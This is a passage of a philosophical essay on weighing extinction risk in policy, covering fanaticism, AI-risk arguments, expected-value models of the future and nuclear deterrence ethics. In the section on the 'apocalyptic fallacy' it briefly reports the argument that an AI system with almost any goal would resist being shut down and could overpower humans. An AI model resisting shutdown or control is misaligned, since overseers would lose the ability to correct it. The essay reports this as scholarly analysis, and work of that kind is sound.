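One repair is to rank policies first by their probability of extinction, and to consider other harms only when there is a tie. There is a good argument for at least breaking the three-way tie. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, point out that two prospects with infinite payoffs can't be equally good if one never turns out worse than the other and sometimes turns out infinitely better. If the treaty leads to extinction only in cases where the arms race would too, the treaty is clearly better.

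Ranking options by extinction risk puts the treaty above the arms race, but it puts conquest above both. It would require a government to kill 100 million people if that reduced the risk by one in ten billion. Two options would almost never carry exactly the same risk, so deaths short of extinction would almost never affect the choice. This effectively suspends proportionality, because no finite harm could ever be excessive. The necessity requirement would hardly help, since the treaty, though less harmful, doesn't lower the risk quite as much as conquest does.

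Beckstead and Thomas discuss the equivalent attitude towards infinite gains. They worry that it would leave people clueless, because nobody can tell how most actions affect the probability of such gains. A defender can reply that whatever helps humanity survive usually helps people in ordinary ways too, so ranking actions by their chance of infinite gains will mostly match ranking them by their ordinary benefits. Beckstead and Thomas see some merit in this reply but think it still gets the reasons wrong. For instance, the main reason to prevent climate change might become the small chance that later generations would find a way to achieve infinite value. The two rankings also differ on the war of conquest.

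The other fix is to treat extinction as a very large but finite loss. If it counts as 8 billion deaths, roughly the number of people alive, the treaty is by far the best policy and conquest is much worse. Probabilities then matter again, as does the difference between possible and certain extinction.

But someone has to choose how many deaths extinction counts as. If the number is 10²⁰, perhaps to allow for everyone who might otherwise have lived, conquest beats the treaty again. Its extra one-in-ten-billion reduction in extinction risk is then worth 10 billion lives, a hundred times as many as the war would kill. Whatever the right number is, a large enough finite loss justifies the same massacre as ranking by extinction risk.

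### Fanaticism

In philosophy, fanaticism means letting a tiny probability of a vast gain or loss dominate a decision. Most people find this absurd, but it is surprisingly hard to avoid.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a dying man who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time. Each later swap again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the man holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and he dies that night. Each trade looked like an improvement, but the last ticket seems far worse than the first.

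Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. On a *reckless* theory, any sure thing is worth giving up for an arbitrarily tiny chance of something good enough. On a *timid* theory, in some cases no increase in a payoff, however large, is worth a tiny fall in the probability of getting it. On the third kind of theory, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

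The same problem arises for losses. A reckless person would accept a terrible loss for certain to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently larger one. A timid person would sometimes risk an incomparably worse disaster to make disaster slightly less likely. Beckstead and Thomas think timidity is especially implausible for losses, because additional years of suffering don't seem to matter less as they accumulate.

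Nick Bostrom illustrates the danger of recklessness with a story called Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises a huge reward. Pascal is almost sure the stranger is lying, but the stranger can always name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. A stranger who threatened to destroy humanity could exploit a government in the same way.

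*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) accepts the counterintuitive conclusion. In its main example, a donor can give $2,000 to a charity that will certainly save one person from malaria, or to research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the distant future. Wilkinson admits that his intuition favors the malaria charity. But he distrusts intuitions about probability, and cites evidence that jurors are as likely to convict on a fingerprint test with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on one with a rate of 1 in 1 million.

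Wilkinson's main argument is that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse. Suppose one gamble with lives at stake is better than another. It should presumably still be better if the number of lives in every outcome doubled. Wilkinson shows that people who reject fanaticism must either deny this or accept that an imperceptible difference in probability can matter more than any difference in the number of lives. They also have to let their choices depend on events they can't affect, such as how much value there was in ancient Egypt. For example, if total value has an upper limit, the value of saving someone now depends on how close past lives have brought the world to that limit. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson defends this last argument against two recent critics.

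Recklessness also has serious problems. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless person who thinks an infinite payoff is even possible must prefer any chance of it to any finite good. With one more plausible assumption, he must try to maximize that chance whatever else he gives up. For losses, this amounts to ranking policies by extinction risk, at least if extinction might be infinitely bad. Treating the loss as finite therefore requires some limit on how large it can be, or the reasoning may lead back to treating it as infinite. According to a summary of *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Christian Tarsney argues that people's preferences may be incomplete, so that they are committed to neither fanaticism nor its opposite.

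This debate is unresolved, but even Wilkinson's side offers little support to Schell. A fanatic still demands a larger stake when the chance is smaller, so he doesn't treat a possible loss as a certain one. Beckstead and Thomas compare how good different prospects are. They don't assume that people must always choose the best one, and they set aside cases in which someone's rights are violated. A fanatic about value could therefore agree that the war of conquest has the better expected outcome and still refuse to wage it, because it would mean deliberately killing civilians. But if the deaths were a side effect, only proportionality would protect the civilians, and on the fanatic's figures it would protect very few of them.

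### The charge of an apocalyptic fallacy

Critics have accused people who warn about AI of making Schell's mistake. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement, signed by many researchers and company heads, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In *AI vs The Bomb*, the philosopher Don Howard responded that such warnings involve an "apocalyptic fallacy". If someone assigns infinite negative utility to an outcome, he wrote, that outcome outweighs everything else in a cost-benefit analysis, however improbable it is, and nobody can rationally compare the options.

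Howard is right about the mathematics, and his description fits Schell closely, but it doesn't fit the statement he was criticizing. That statement puts AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war", and someone who thought extinction infinitely bad probably wouldn't put it alongside ordinary pandemics. The statement also doesn't say that the probability is low.

The usual arguments that AI might cause extinction don't depend on treating extinction as an infinite loss either. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, describe two ways it might happen. People might misuse AI or have an accident with it, for instance by creating a lethal pathogen, or AI systems might pursue goals that conflict with human survival. The argument for the second is that people can't specify exactly what they want, that a system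 with almost any goal has reason to avoid being shut down, and that a system much more intelligent than humans could resist them. Any of these claims might be false, but they are reasons to think extinction might happen, and they don't depend on how bad it would be.

Howard also complains that there is no scientific basis for predicting extinction from AI, whereas nuclear winter and climate change rest on solid science. This objection is about evidence and does not depend on treating extinction as an infinite loss. But he draws the contrast too sharply, because good science about a disaster does not necessarily show that it would kill everyone. Jim Holt, reviewing the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* in The New York Review of Books, reports that Schell's theory about the ozone layer has not held up, and that Ord thinks nuclear winter is unlikely to cause extinction. Ord puts the existential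 risk over the next century at one in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change.

### A legal argument that judges the outcome

Some arguments about AI come close to Schell's without treating the loss as infinite. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They start from the premise that experts generally agree the risk is above zero, though its size is unknown, and infer the duty from how great the harm could be. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying action against serious or irreversible damage.

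Druzin and colleagues also rely on the right to life, which forbids states from taking life arbitrarily. The UN Human Rights Committee counts a killing as arbitrary if it has no basis in law, is disproportionate to its aim, or is unnecessary because less harmful means are available. Druzin and colleagues apply this proportionality test to a scenario in which the existential threat has "played itself out". They conclude that aims such as medical research or national defence "could never be justifiable" if the unintended result were human extinction.

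Proportionality in war depends on the harm an attacker could *expect*, not on the harm he actually caused. Almost everyone would agree that no medical discovery is worth the extinction of the people it was meant to cure, but this compares the benefits of AI with an extinction that has already happened, and so has a probability of 100%.

Suppose a medical AI system would save 1 million lives. If it adds a one-in-a-trillion risk of killing all 8 billion people, the expected loss is less than a hundredth of a life. If it adds a 1% risk, the expected loss is 80 million lives. The first system is easily proportionate and the second is wildly disproportionate. They look the same if we judge them from after an extinction, because we are then assuming that the loss has occurred. Schell also erased the difference between possible and certain extinction, by treating the loss as infinite.

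Druzin and colleagues are discussing a prohibition on taking life, so it is natural to ask whether a particular loss of life would violate it. But a court reviewing a police shooting normally asks what the officer had reason to believe at the time. Druzin and colleagues also go beyond the legal question when they say that the "inherent disproportionality" of extinction supports taking precautions now. It supports them only in proportion to how likely extinction is and how much the precautions would reduce the risk.

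Their case for regulation doesn't need this step. They cite a 2011 opinion from the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which applied precaution where the evidence was insufficient but there were "plausible indications of potential risks". That test is more sensible than requiring only a probability above zero. A government could use it to dismiss Pascal's mugger while taking seriously a danger that many experts have given reasons to fear.

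A regulator that takes precautions against extinction must still decide how much precaution is enough. Opponents of regulation argue that the known benefits of AI outweigh a speculative danger. Druzin and colleagues answer that the law requires precautions to be cost-effective, not to pass a cost-benefit test. They follow the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in defining cost-effectiveness as achieving a given end by the least costly means. This closely resembles the just-war requirement of necessity, and by itself it doesn't limit how much harm may be done to achieve the end. If a ban on all medical AI were the least costly way to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction, it would be cost-effective, and only proportionality would rule it out for sacrificing 1 million lives to save, on average, a small fraction of one.

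They also think it logical to make developers understand a system's possible harms, including any existential threat, before a government allows it on the market. They admit that shifting the burden of proof to developers does not yet have enough international support. If developers had to show that the risk was zero, no advanced system would pass, however much good it might do. Requiring them to show that the risk was below a stated level would avoid this problem, and regulators could then argue about the level.

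### When the estimated risk is high

People who think AI has a 10% or greater chance of causing extinction can answer Howard that they aren't multiplying a tiny probability by infinity. Ord estimates a one in ten chance of existential catastrophe from AI over the next century, though he calls the case for it speculative and his figure covers more than extinction. If the chance of extinction itself were 10%, the expected loss would be 800 million lives, even counting only people alive today. A measure that reduced the chance to 9% would save 80 million lives in expectation, which a person can value highly without being a fanatic.

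The same figures also limit how much harm the measure may do. If it killed 100 million people, it would be disproportionate even on a simple count of lives, and McMahan's stricter standard for harm to innocent people would rule it out at a much lower death toll. Someone who called extinction infinitely bad could not recognize any such limit.

A high overall risk doesn't make every measure against it important, because proportionality depends on how much the measure changes the risk. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% and a measure would lower it by one in a trillion. With 8 billion lives at stake, the measure would save less than a hundredth of a life on average, which couldn't justify killing anyone. Its supporter could make it seem worth more only by counting extinction as a vastly larger loss, and the argument would then depend on a tiny probability despite the 10% overall risk.

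Anyone who gives this answer also has to accept that evidence could weaken the case. If critics showed that the chance of extinction was one in a million, the expected loss would fall from 800 million lives to 8,000. That would still justify some precautions, but much less drastic ones. Saying that any chance of extinction is too much would not answer the critics.

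## How much weight extinction carries in a finite calculation

The figure of 8 billion deaths leaves out everyone who would have been born later. If it is a loss that those people never exist, extinction is far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, though the loss is still finite. How much worse depends on how long humanity would otherwise have lasted.

### Whether it matters that later generations exist

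In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, McMahan (1986) claimed that ensuring the existence of future generations is "of the utmost moral importance". He needed the claim to show that nuclear war would be worse than Soviet domination. Some people thought that, for future generations, Soviet domination would be worse. On their view, nobody can harm or wrong people who never exist, so if humanity died out in a nuclear war, the descendants who were never born would lose nothing, whereas descendants born under a Soviet empire would have to live in it. The columnist David Watt had written that people who accept the risks of deterrence for themselves "need not shrink from taking them" for their descendants.

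McMahan replied with a point he took from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A Soviet conquest would change which people met, whom they married and when they conceived their children. Eventually, everyone alive would be someone who would not have existed without the conquest. If their lives were worth living, the conquest would not have made them worse off. The reason to spare them from tyranny must therefore be impersonal. McMahan thought that, in those terms, it mattered more that people with worthwhile lives should exist than that they should escape a regime that would not last forever.

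His main positive argument starts from the judgment, which almost everyone accepts, that it is wrong to bring a child into existence if its life will predictably be worse than no life at all. The natural explanation is that doing so harms the child. But if starting a miserable life harms the person who lives it, starting a good life must benefit that person. Most people think there is some moral reason to benefit others, so there is some moral reason to create people whose lives will be good.

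One could resist the conclusion by saying that morality forbids harm but never requires anyone to do good, or that people aren't responsible for what they fail to do. McMahan found both replies too extreme. The first would permit a government to let the quality of life collapse when it could easily prevent this, as long as people lost only happiness and did not suffer. The second would excuse people who stood by while others came to harm. He also rejected an appeal to rights because, although a person who never exists has no right to be created, an act can be wrong without violating anyone's rights.

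The most tempting reply is the Complainant Requirement, which says that an act is wrong only if it is bad, or worse, for someone. A miserable child could complain of having been created, but a child who was never conceived could not complain of missing a happy life. McMahan answered with another of Parfit's examples, in which a society chooses a policy that slightly benefits people now alive but leads to a much lower quality of life in the distant future. The policy also changes who is born, so none of those later people can complain about it, yet it still seems wrong.

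That example refutes the Complainant Requirement, but it supports McMahan's conclusion less than he thought. People will exist whichever policy the society chooses, so a critic can accept that if there are going to be people, it is better that they live well, and still deny that it is better for there to be people at all. McMahan accepted the conclusion only "by default", because he knew of no alternative.

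Even if McMahan was right, his argument gives no figure for how bad extinction is. He compared extinction with a decision to settle only one planet when humanity could settle two. Each would prevent roughly the same number of good lives, yet most people think extinction is far worse. He explained the difference by saying that extinction would also end the development of human culture and destroy much of the meaning in the lives of people now alive, who count on later generations to finish their projects and appreciate their work. Neither loss doubles when the number of possible future people doubles.

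He also denied that greater numbers can always make up for worse lives. If they could, an enormous population whose lives were barely worth living would be better than a smaller one that flourished, which philosophers call the Repugnant Conclusion. He proposed that below a certain quality of life, no increase in numbers could compensate for a further decline. Anyone who agrees can't calculate how bad extinction would be by multiplying the number of possible people by a fixed value per life.

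### Parfit's comparison and Nye's alternative

Parfit put more weight on numbers. At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. According to Jim Holt's review in *The New York Review of Books*, Parfit guessed that most people would see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

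With 8 billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second would kill 80 million more. On a count of deaths alone, the difference between peace and the first war is 99 times the difference between the two wars. If later lives count equally, Parfit's ranking is correct provided the survivors of the first war would have more than 7.84 billion descendants, about one generation the size of today's population. (This ignores the births lost while the survivors rebuilt.) Someone who cares very little about future people can therefore agree with Parfit about which difference is greater, but would have to care a good deal more to agree that it is *very much* greater.

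The comparison matters for nuclear policy because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. In a note to his essay, McMahan wrote that the theory of nuclear winter, developed after he had finished the essay, implied that extinction was much more likely than people had thought. Johannes Kattan (2022), in *Extinction risks and resilience*, cites a later estimate that a war between NATO and Russia would kill about 5 billion people, or 67% of humanity, within two years. He still thinks extinction unlikely, partly because the southern hemisphere and coastal regions would cool much less. Such a war would be two-thirds as bad as extinction if we count only present deaths, but it might be a tiny fraction as bad if we also count future people and the future holds a great many of them.

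Nye declines to add up future lives in this way. He thinks the present generation owes later ones roughly equal access to important values such as life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness, and that this depends on a high chance of survival. He contrasts this duty with trying to add up the interests of "centuries of unknown people", a total that nobody can know. People today have no idea what people living in 8,000 years will value or what risks they will accept.

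Under this standard, a government has met its duty to later generations once it has secured a high chance of survival, however many people the future might hold. But Nye doesn't say how high the chance must be, or how much a government should sacrifice to raise it from 95% to 99%. His standard also faces the objection that McMahan was trying to answer. People who are never born can't lack equal access to anything, so the duty to prevent extinction can't rest on fairness between generations alone.

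The philosopher Samuel Scheffler suggests another basis, close to McMahan's point about meaning. People looking for a cure for cancer or trying to build fairer institutions would find much of their work pointless if humanity were about to die out. Holt likes this account because it limits what the living must sacrifice, since they need humanity to outlast them by a long time but not forever.

### The size of the future and the chance of reaching it

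Bostrom argues that humanity might flourish for billions of years, so the people who could live in the future vastly outnumber those alive today. Extinction would prevent all their lives, so he concludes that even a very small reduction in its probability would do more expected good than almost anything else. If the future would otherwise hold 10¹⁶ people, for example, lowering the risk by one in a billion would save 10 million lives in expectation.

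In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad (2023) calls this conclusion the astronomical value thesis. He accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count and that expected value is the right measure, but he disputes the arithmetic. Many people who hold the thesis also think the risk of extinction is very high, and if it stays high, humanity will probably not survive for billions of years. At a 20% risk per century, the chance of surviving 100 centuries is about one in 5 billion.

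Let *v* be the value of a century of human life and *r* the risk of extinction in each century, and assume that neither ever changes. If a century's value counts only when humanity survives it, the expected value of the future is:

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

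The value of reducing the risk follows from the same assumptions. Call the expected value of the future *V*. Humanity has a 1 − *r* chance of getting through this century. If it does, it gains *v* and then faces exactly the same prospects again, which are worth *V*. So:

*V* = (1 − *r*)(*v* + *V*)

If someone removed this century's risk entirely, the value would rise to *v* + *V*. The gain is *v* whether the risk was 20% or 0.1%, because humanity would still face the risk in every later century.

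Reducing the risk partially is worth proportionately less than eliminating it. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century's value, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. On these assumptions, a reduction of a given number of percentage points does less for the long-term future when the risk is higher, so people who are more pessimistic about the risk have less reason to value it. Lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.005*v* if it starts at 20%, and 0.5*v* if it starts at 0.2%.

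A century of human life is still an enormous good, and removing a 20% chance of losing it would be a great achievement. Thorstad denies only that small reductions in risk must far outweigh everything else. An action that lowered this century's risk by a trillionth would be worth a trillionth as much as a century of human life, and he thinks lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

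He also tries more generous assumptions. If the value of each century grows in a straight line, so that the tenth is worth ten times as much as the first, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth half of the present century. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5 centuries. It is worth about 60 centuries if value grows with the cube of time, as it might if people settled space in every direction at once. Growth raises the value of the cut far more when the risk is low. With a risk of 0.2%, a 10% cut is worth nearly 50,000 centuries if value grows with the square of time.

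Even a permanent reduction in extinction risk may achieve less than people expect. If the risk is 20% in every century and value doesn't grow, cutting it by a tenth forever is worth five-ninths of a century, while cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries.

Holt uses a similar model to argue that valuing the future can require too much sacrifice. At Ord's estimate of a one-in-six risk, halving the risk in every century adds six centuries to the expected future. If people removed every man-made danger, perhaps by giving up technology, only natural risks of about one in 10,000 a century would remain, and the future would be worth 10,000 centuries. Each reduction in risk makes the future longer and the next reduction more valuable, so Holt concludes that anyone who reasons this way must make almost unlimited sacrifices.

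Holt's gains are larger than Thorstad's because he considers permanently removing nearly all risk, which no known policy could do. Giving up technology would also make each century worth less. People could stop making sacrifices once the losses from reducing risk further outweighed the gains. Holt's objection works against someone who would sacrifice anything for safety, but it doesn't show that everyone who counts future lives must do so.

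### If the danger is temporary

Thorstad's result depends on the risk staying high. Suppose the risk is *r* this century and a much lower *s* in every later one. Surviving this century is worth *v* for the century itself and *v*(1 − *s*)/*s* for the rest of the future, a total of *v*/*s*. Removing this century's risk raises the chance of surviving it by *r*, so the gain is *r* × *v*/*s*. If *r* and *s* are both 20%, the gain is *v*, as before, but if *r* stays at 20% and *s* falls to 0.01%, the gain rises to 2,000*v*.

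Thorstad calls the idea that risk will fall sharply the "time of perils" hypothesis, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. The hypothesis restores very large values only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. The table gives the value, in centuries like the present one, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when the risk is 20% throughout the dangerous period.

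| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Humanity would almost certainly not survive 50 centuries at 20%, so the safety that might follow hardly affects the value of acting now.

Thorstad thinks the usual reasons for expecting such a fall in risk are weak. Carl Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they say little about how wisdom would reduce the risk that much. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that rich societies will spend more on safety because they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose. Thorstad replies that most of the risk comes from new technology, not consumption, and that safety research can be dangerous too, since a device that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards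 it. Settling other planets would protect people against volcanoes, but an engineered disease or a hostile superintelligence could probably reach Mars.

Thorstad does not assess the argument that advanced AI might end the danger, for instance by putting civilization under a single authority able to manage every other risk. People who believe this have reason to think that getting through the arrival of AI safely is worth far more than one century. But this is a separate prediction, and evidence that AI might kill everyone this century does not show that humanity would be safe for a million years if it survived.

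But the hypothesis can affect the calculation even if it is unlikely to be true. If someone thinks there is a 1% chance that the risk will fall to 0.01% after this century, and otherwise expects it to stay at 20%, then removing this century's risk would be worth about 21*v*. Nearly all of that value would come from the unlikely case.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, points out that uncertainty about a constant risk has a similar effect. The economist Nicholas Stern used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, which Yew-Kwang Ng thinks is at least ten times too high. The future is worth about 10 centuries at Stern's rate and about 100 at a tenth of that rate. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should therefore expect about 55 centuries, which is what a risk of 1.8% per century would give, even though the average of the two risks is over 5% per century. The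 critique also quotes Beckstead's view that giving either a very high or a very low probability to humanity's surviving for a billion years would be overconfident.

These replies make it hard to dismiss large values altogether, but they also bring back the problem of fanaticism. The lower the future risk someone is willing to imagine, the larger the possible gain. With a 20% risk this century, even a one-in-a-million chance that the later risk will be one in a trillion makes removing the present risk worth 200,000*v*. A calculation that depends on such a remote possibility is a poor basis for imposing serious burdens on anyone.

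### What present lives already justify

Governments have good reason to do more about catastrophic risks even if they give no weight to future generations. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley reach this conclusion in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), using the method that American agencies apply to road safety and pollution. Economists estimate how much people will pay to reduce their own risk of death, often from the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, they would together pay $7 million to save one life on average, a sum economists call the value of a statistical life.

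Shulman and Thornley rely mainly on Ord's estimates of the risks over the next century: 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together, these give at least a 17% chance of an event that kills 5 billion people or more. If the risk is constant, that is about 1.85% per decade. An American's chance of dying in such an event over the next ten years is then about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

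They propose a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. Most of the money would go toward pandemic preparedness, including prototype vaccines, protective equipment and a network to detect new pathogens in wastewater. Work on AI safety and governance would cost up to $10 billion. They assume that the package would lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.

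Because the benefit might come only at the end of the decade, they discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans already alive, which is still well above the cost. With a risk reduction of 0.5 points, the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits would be more than 20 times the cost.

The assumption that the package would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points is the weakest part of the case. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and to accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. The package would break even if it cut the risk by about 0.06 points, a thirtieth of the risk they assume for the decade. If the true risk is a tenth of their estimate, the package would have to remove a third of it to break even. Ord's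 figure for AI, which covers more than extinction, may also overstate the chance of mass death.

The pandemic measures have firmer support because the case for them doesn't depend on an estimate of extinction risk. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures would cost.

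In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) asks what share of its income a society should spend on reducing that risk if its members care only about their own lives. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones also notes that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which posed a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

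In his model, the risk that AI kills everyone comes only at the end of a ten-year period, and it is 1% without precautions. Spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of this risk, and no amount of money could remove more than half. People should keep spending until another dollar of safety is worth no more to them than another dollar of consumption. They would spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the risk started at 0.5%, they would spend 8.3% a year.

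Jones is very uncertain about these numbers, so he varied them across 10 million simulations. The initial risk, for instance, ranged from zero to 2%, and the removable share from none to all. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations, but zero in 33.1%, because the risk was too small or money did too little to reduce it. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they don't measure how likely spending is to help. He told Dave Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

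The studies differ widely on how much to spend on AI safety. Jones's figure of 15.8% of GDP is about $4.4 trillion a year for the United States, while Shulman and Thornley allow at most $10 billion for AI over a decade. Shulman and Thornley priced particular kinds of work, whereas Jones assumed that more spending would keep buying more safety, with diminishing returns. It is hard to imagine how a government could usefully spend $4.4 trillion on AI safety in a year. But Shulman and Thornley put existing spending on AI risk at less than $100 million a year, and the case for spending much more than that is considerably stronger than the case for any particular total.

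### What exceptional weight adds

Once governments have spent what present lives justify, counting future generations lowers the risk by less than one might expect from their numbers. When Jones includes future people equal in number to the present population, the best level of spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP, and the remaining risk falls from 0.67% to 0.56%. The additional spending is almost as large as the original amount but removes only a third as much risk. Solving his equation for a thousand such generations gives spending of about 83% of GDP, which lowers the risk by only another 0.06 percentage points, to the 0.50% that no spending can remove.

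Shulman and Thornley expect the same pattern in practice, because the best measures come first and later ones partly duplicate them. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1%. Safer research that halved the chance of such an outbreak would cut the overall risk by 0.5 percentage points. If early detection had already halved the chance that an outbreak leads to catastrophe, the same research would cut the risk by only 0.25 points.

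Shulman and Thornley say the argument from future generations "overshoots". A government that acted on it might pay scientists to abandon technologies with even very small risks, or keep people in sealed underground colonies, and cut pensions and medical care to fund this. Voters would reject such a policy. Shulman and Thornley therefore want people who care about the distant future to ask governments only for what cost-benefit analysis supports, including whatever citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. The unpopularity of a moral premise is a good reason not to base a democratic government's policy on it, even though the premise may still be true.

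Counting future generations justifies some measures that present lives alone do not. A refuge that enabled a small group to rebuild civilization would save hardly anyone now alive, so an ordinary analysis would give it little weight. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year to protect future generations, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. A survey that Shulman and Thornley cite suggests that people might be willing. In it, 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that life would become much better.

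Concern for the distant future also changes which dangers take priority. On Ord's figures, a full-scale nuclear war is 50 times as likely as a nuclear war that permanently destroys humanity's prospects. A government that counts only present lives has strong reason to spend money on preventing nuclear war, while one that gives great weight to future generations would move some of that money to reducing the risks from AI and pandemics.

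The effect on proportionality is more troubling, because the number of deaths that could be justified depends on how many future people count. If only present lives count, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point cannot justify killing 100 million people. If 10¹⁶ future people count equally, the same reduction would save 100 trillion lives in expectation, and no death toll short of extinction could outweigh that. On Thorstad's model with a constant 20% risk per century, the reduction is worth a twentieth as much as a century of human life, or about 500 million lives if a century is worth 10 billion. That still limits the killing that could be justified, but much less strictly than counting only present lives does.

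McMahan's argument does not support using future lives in this way. He argued that there is some moral reason to bring good lives into existence but left open how strong it is. Someone can accept that reason and still deny that creating one person makes up for killing another, for example by holding that a couple who plan to have two children may not kill a neighbour to make room for them.

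## When every option carries a risk of catastrophe

However much weight a government gives to extinction, it still has to choose between policies that might each end in disaster. During the Cold War, Western governments risked nuclear war if they kept their nuclear weapons and Soviet domination if they gave them up. McMahan and Kavka agreed that nuclear war would be worse than Soviet domination but disagreed about which policy to prefer.

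### McMahan's case for disarming

McMahan needed his claim about future generations for the first step of a longer argument:

1. Nuclear war would be worse than Soviet domination for future generations, for the countries at war and for everyone else.
2. It is therefore considerably more important to prevent nuclear war than to prevent Soviet domination.
3. Deterrence would probably prevent domination, but it carried a significant risk of nuclear war, even within about 30 years.
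4. If the United States disarmed and relied on non-nuclear defence, nuclear war would become less likely. Domination would become more likely, but not by significantly more.
5. The other drawbacks of disarming would not outweigh this gain.
6. A policy is better than another if it makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a much less bad one more likely. The increase must not be significantly greater than the decrease, and side effects must not outweigh the gain.
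7. Unilateral disarmament was therefore better than the existing policy of deterrence.

He did not conclude that disarming was the best policy of all. An arsenal just large enough to deter a nuclear attack, and meant for nothing else, might be better than either.

To support the first step, McMahan pointed out that most people under Soviet rule seemed to find their lives worth living, and he expected most people in the West would too. Anyone who preferred death could still choose it, whereas a nuclear war would kill people whatever they preferred. He thought life elsewhere in the world might not get much worse, and asked whether it was better to be a dissident in Poland or to have been one in Iran under the Shah.

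He had several reasons for thinking deterrence might end in war. Both sides were building weapons that could destroy the other's missiles, which gave each a reason to strike first. Either might launch after a false alarm. Their rivalry also encouraged other countries to get the bomb, and living under constant threat sustained fear and hatred. Disarming would weaken most of these causes. For example, an accidental Soviet launch could no longer set off American retaliation.

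Step 4 is the weakest because a disarmed country is vulnerable to nuclear blackmail. McMahan admitted that this risk might rise significantly if Soviet leaders were as aggressive as their critics said. He replied that blackmail would frighten other countries into arming themselves, and that Moscow would struggle to control a large population united against communism. He also counted a few coercive strikes on American cities as part of the harm of domination, not as nuclear war. Counting them this way keeps the risk of nuclear war under disarmament low, but it makes domination worse than a bloodless surrender.

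### Kavka's rule

Kavka thought people choosing between disasters often know too little to calculate expected values. They may know which disaster is worse and which is more likely, but not by how much. For these cases he proposed the Disaster Avoidance Principle in 1980, under which one chooses the policy that minimizes the probability of any disaster. He concluded that the United States should keep its deterrent because he thought deterrence gave the better chance of avoiding both disasters, even though it made the worse one more likely.

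In an invented example, a government has the following estimates, and war and domination cannot both happen.

| | Deterrence | Disarmament |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 2% | 0.5% |
| Soviet domination | 1% | 5% |
| Either disaster | 3% | 5.5% |

Kavka's rule favours deterrence, but an expected-value calculation may not, because it also depends on how bad each disaster is. Disarming lowers the chance of war by 1.5 points and raises the chance of domination by 4 points, so it has the lower expected loss only if war is more than about 2.67 times as bad as domination (4 ÷ 1.5). If domination counts as a loss of 1 and war as a loss of 2, the expected loss is 0.05 under deterrence and 0.06 under disarmament. If war counts as a loss of 10, the expected loss is 0.21 under deterrence and 0.10 under disarmament.

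McMahan's sixth step does not settle this example, because the risk of domination rises by much more than the risk of war falls. But he did say that the more important it is to prevent war, the larger the increase in the risk of domination people should accept, and the figure of 2.67 makes that relationship exact.

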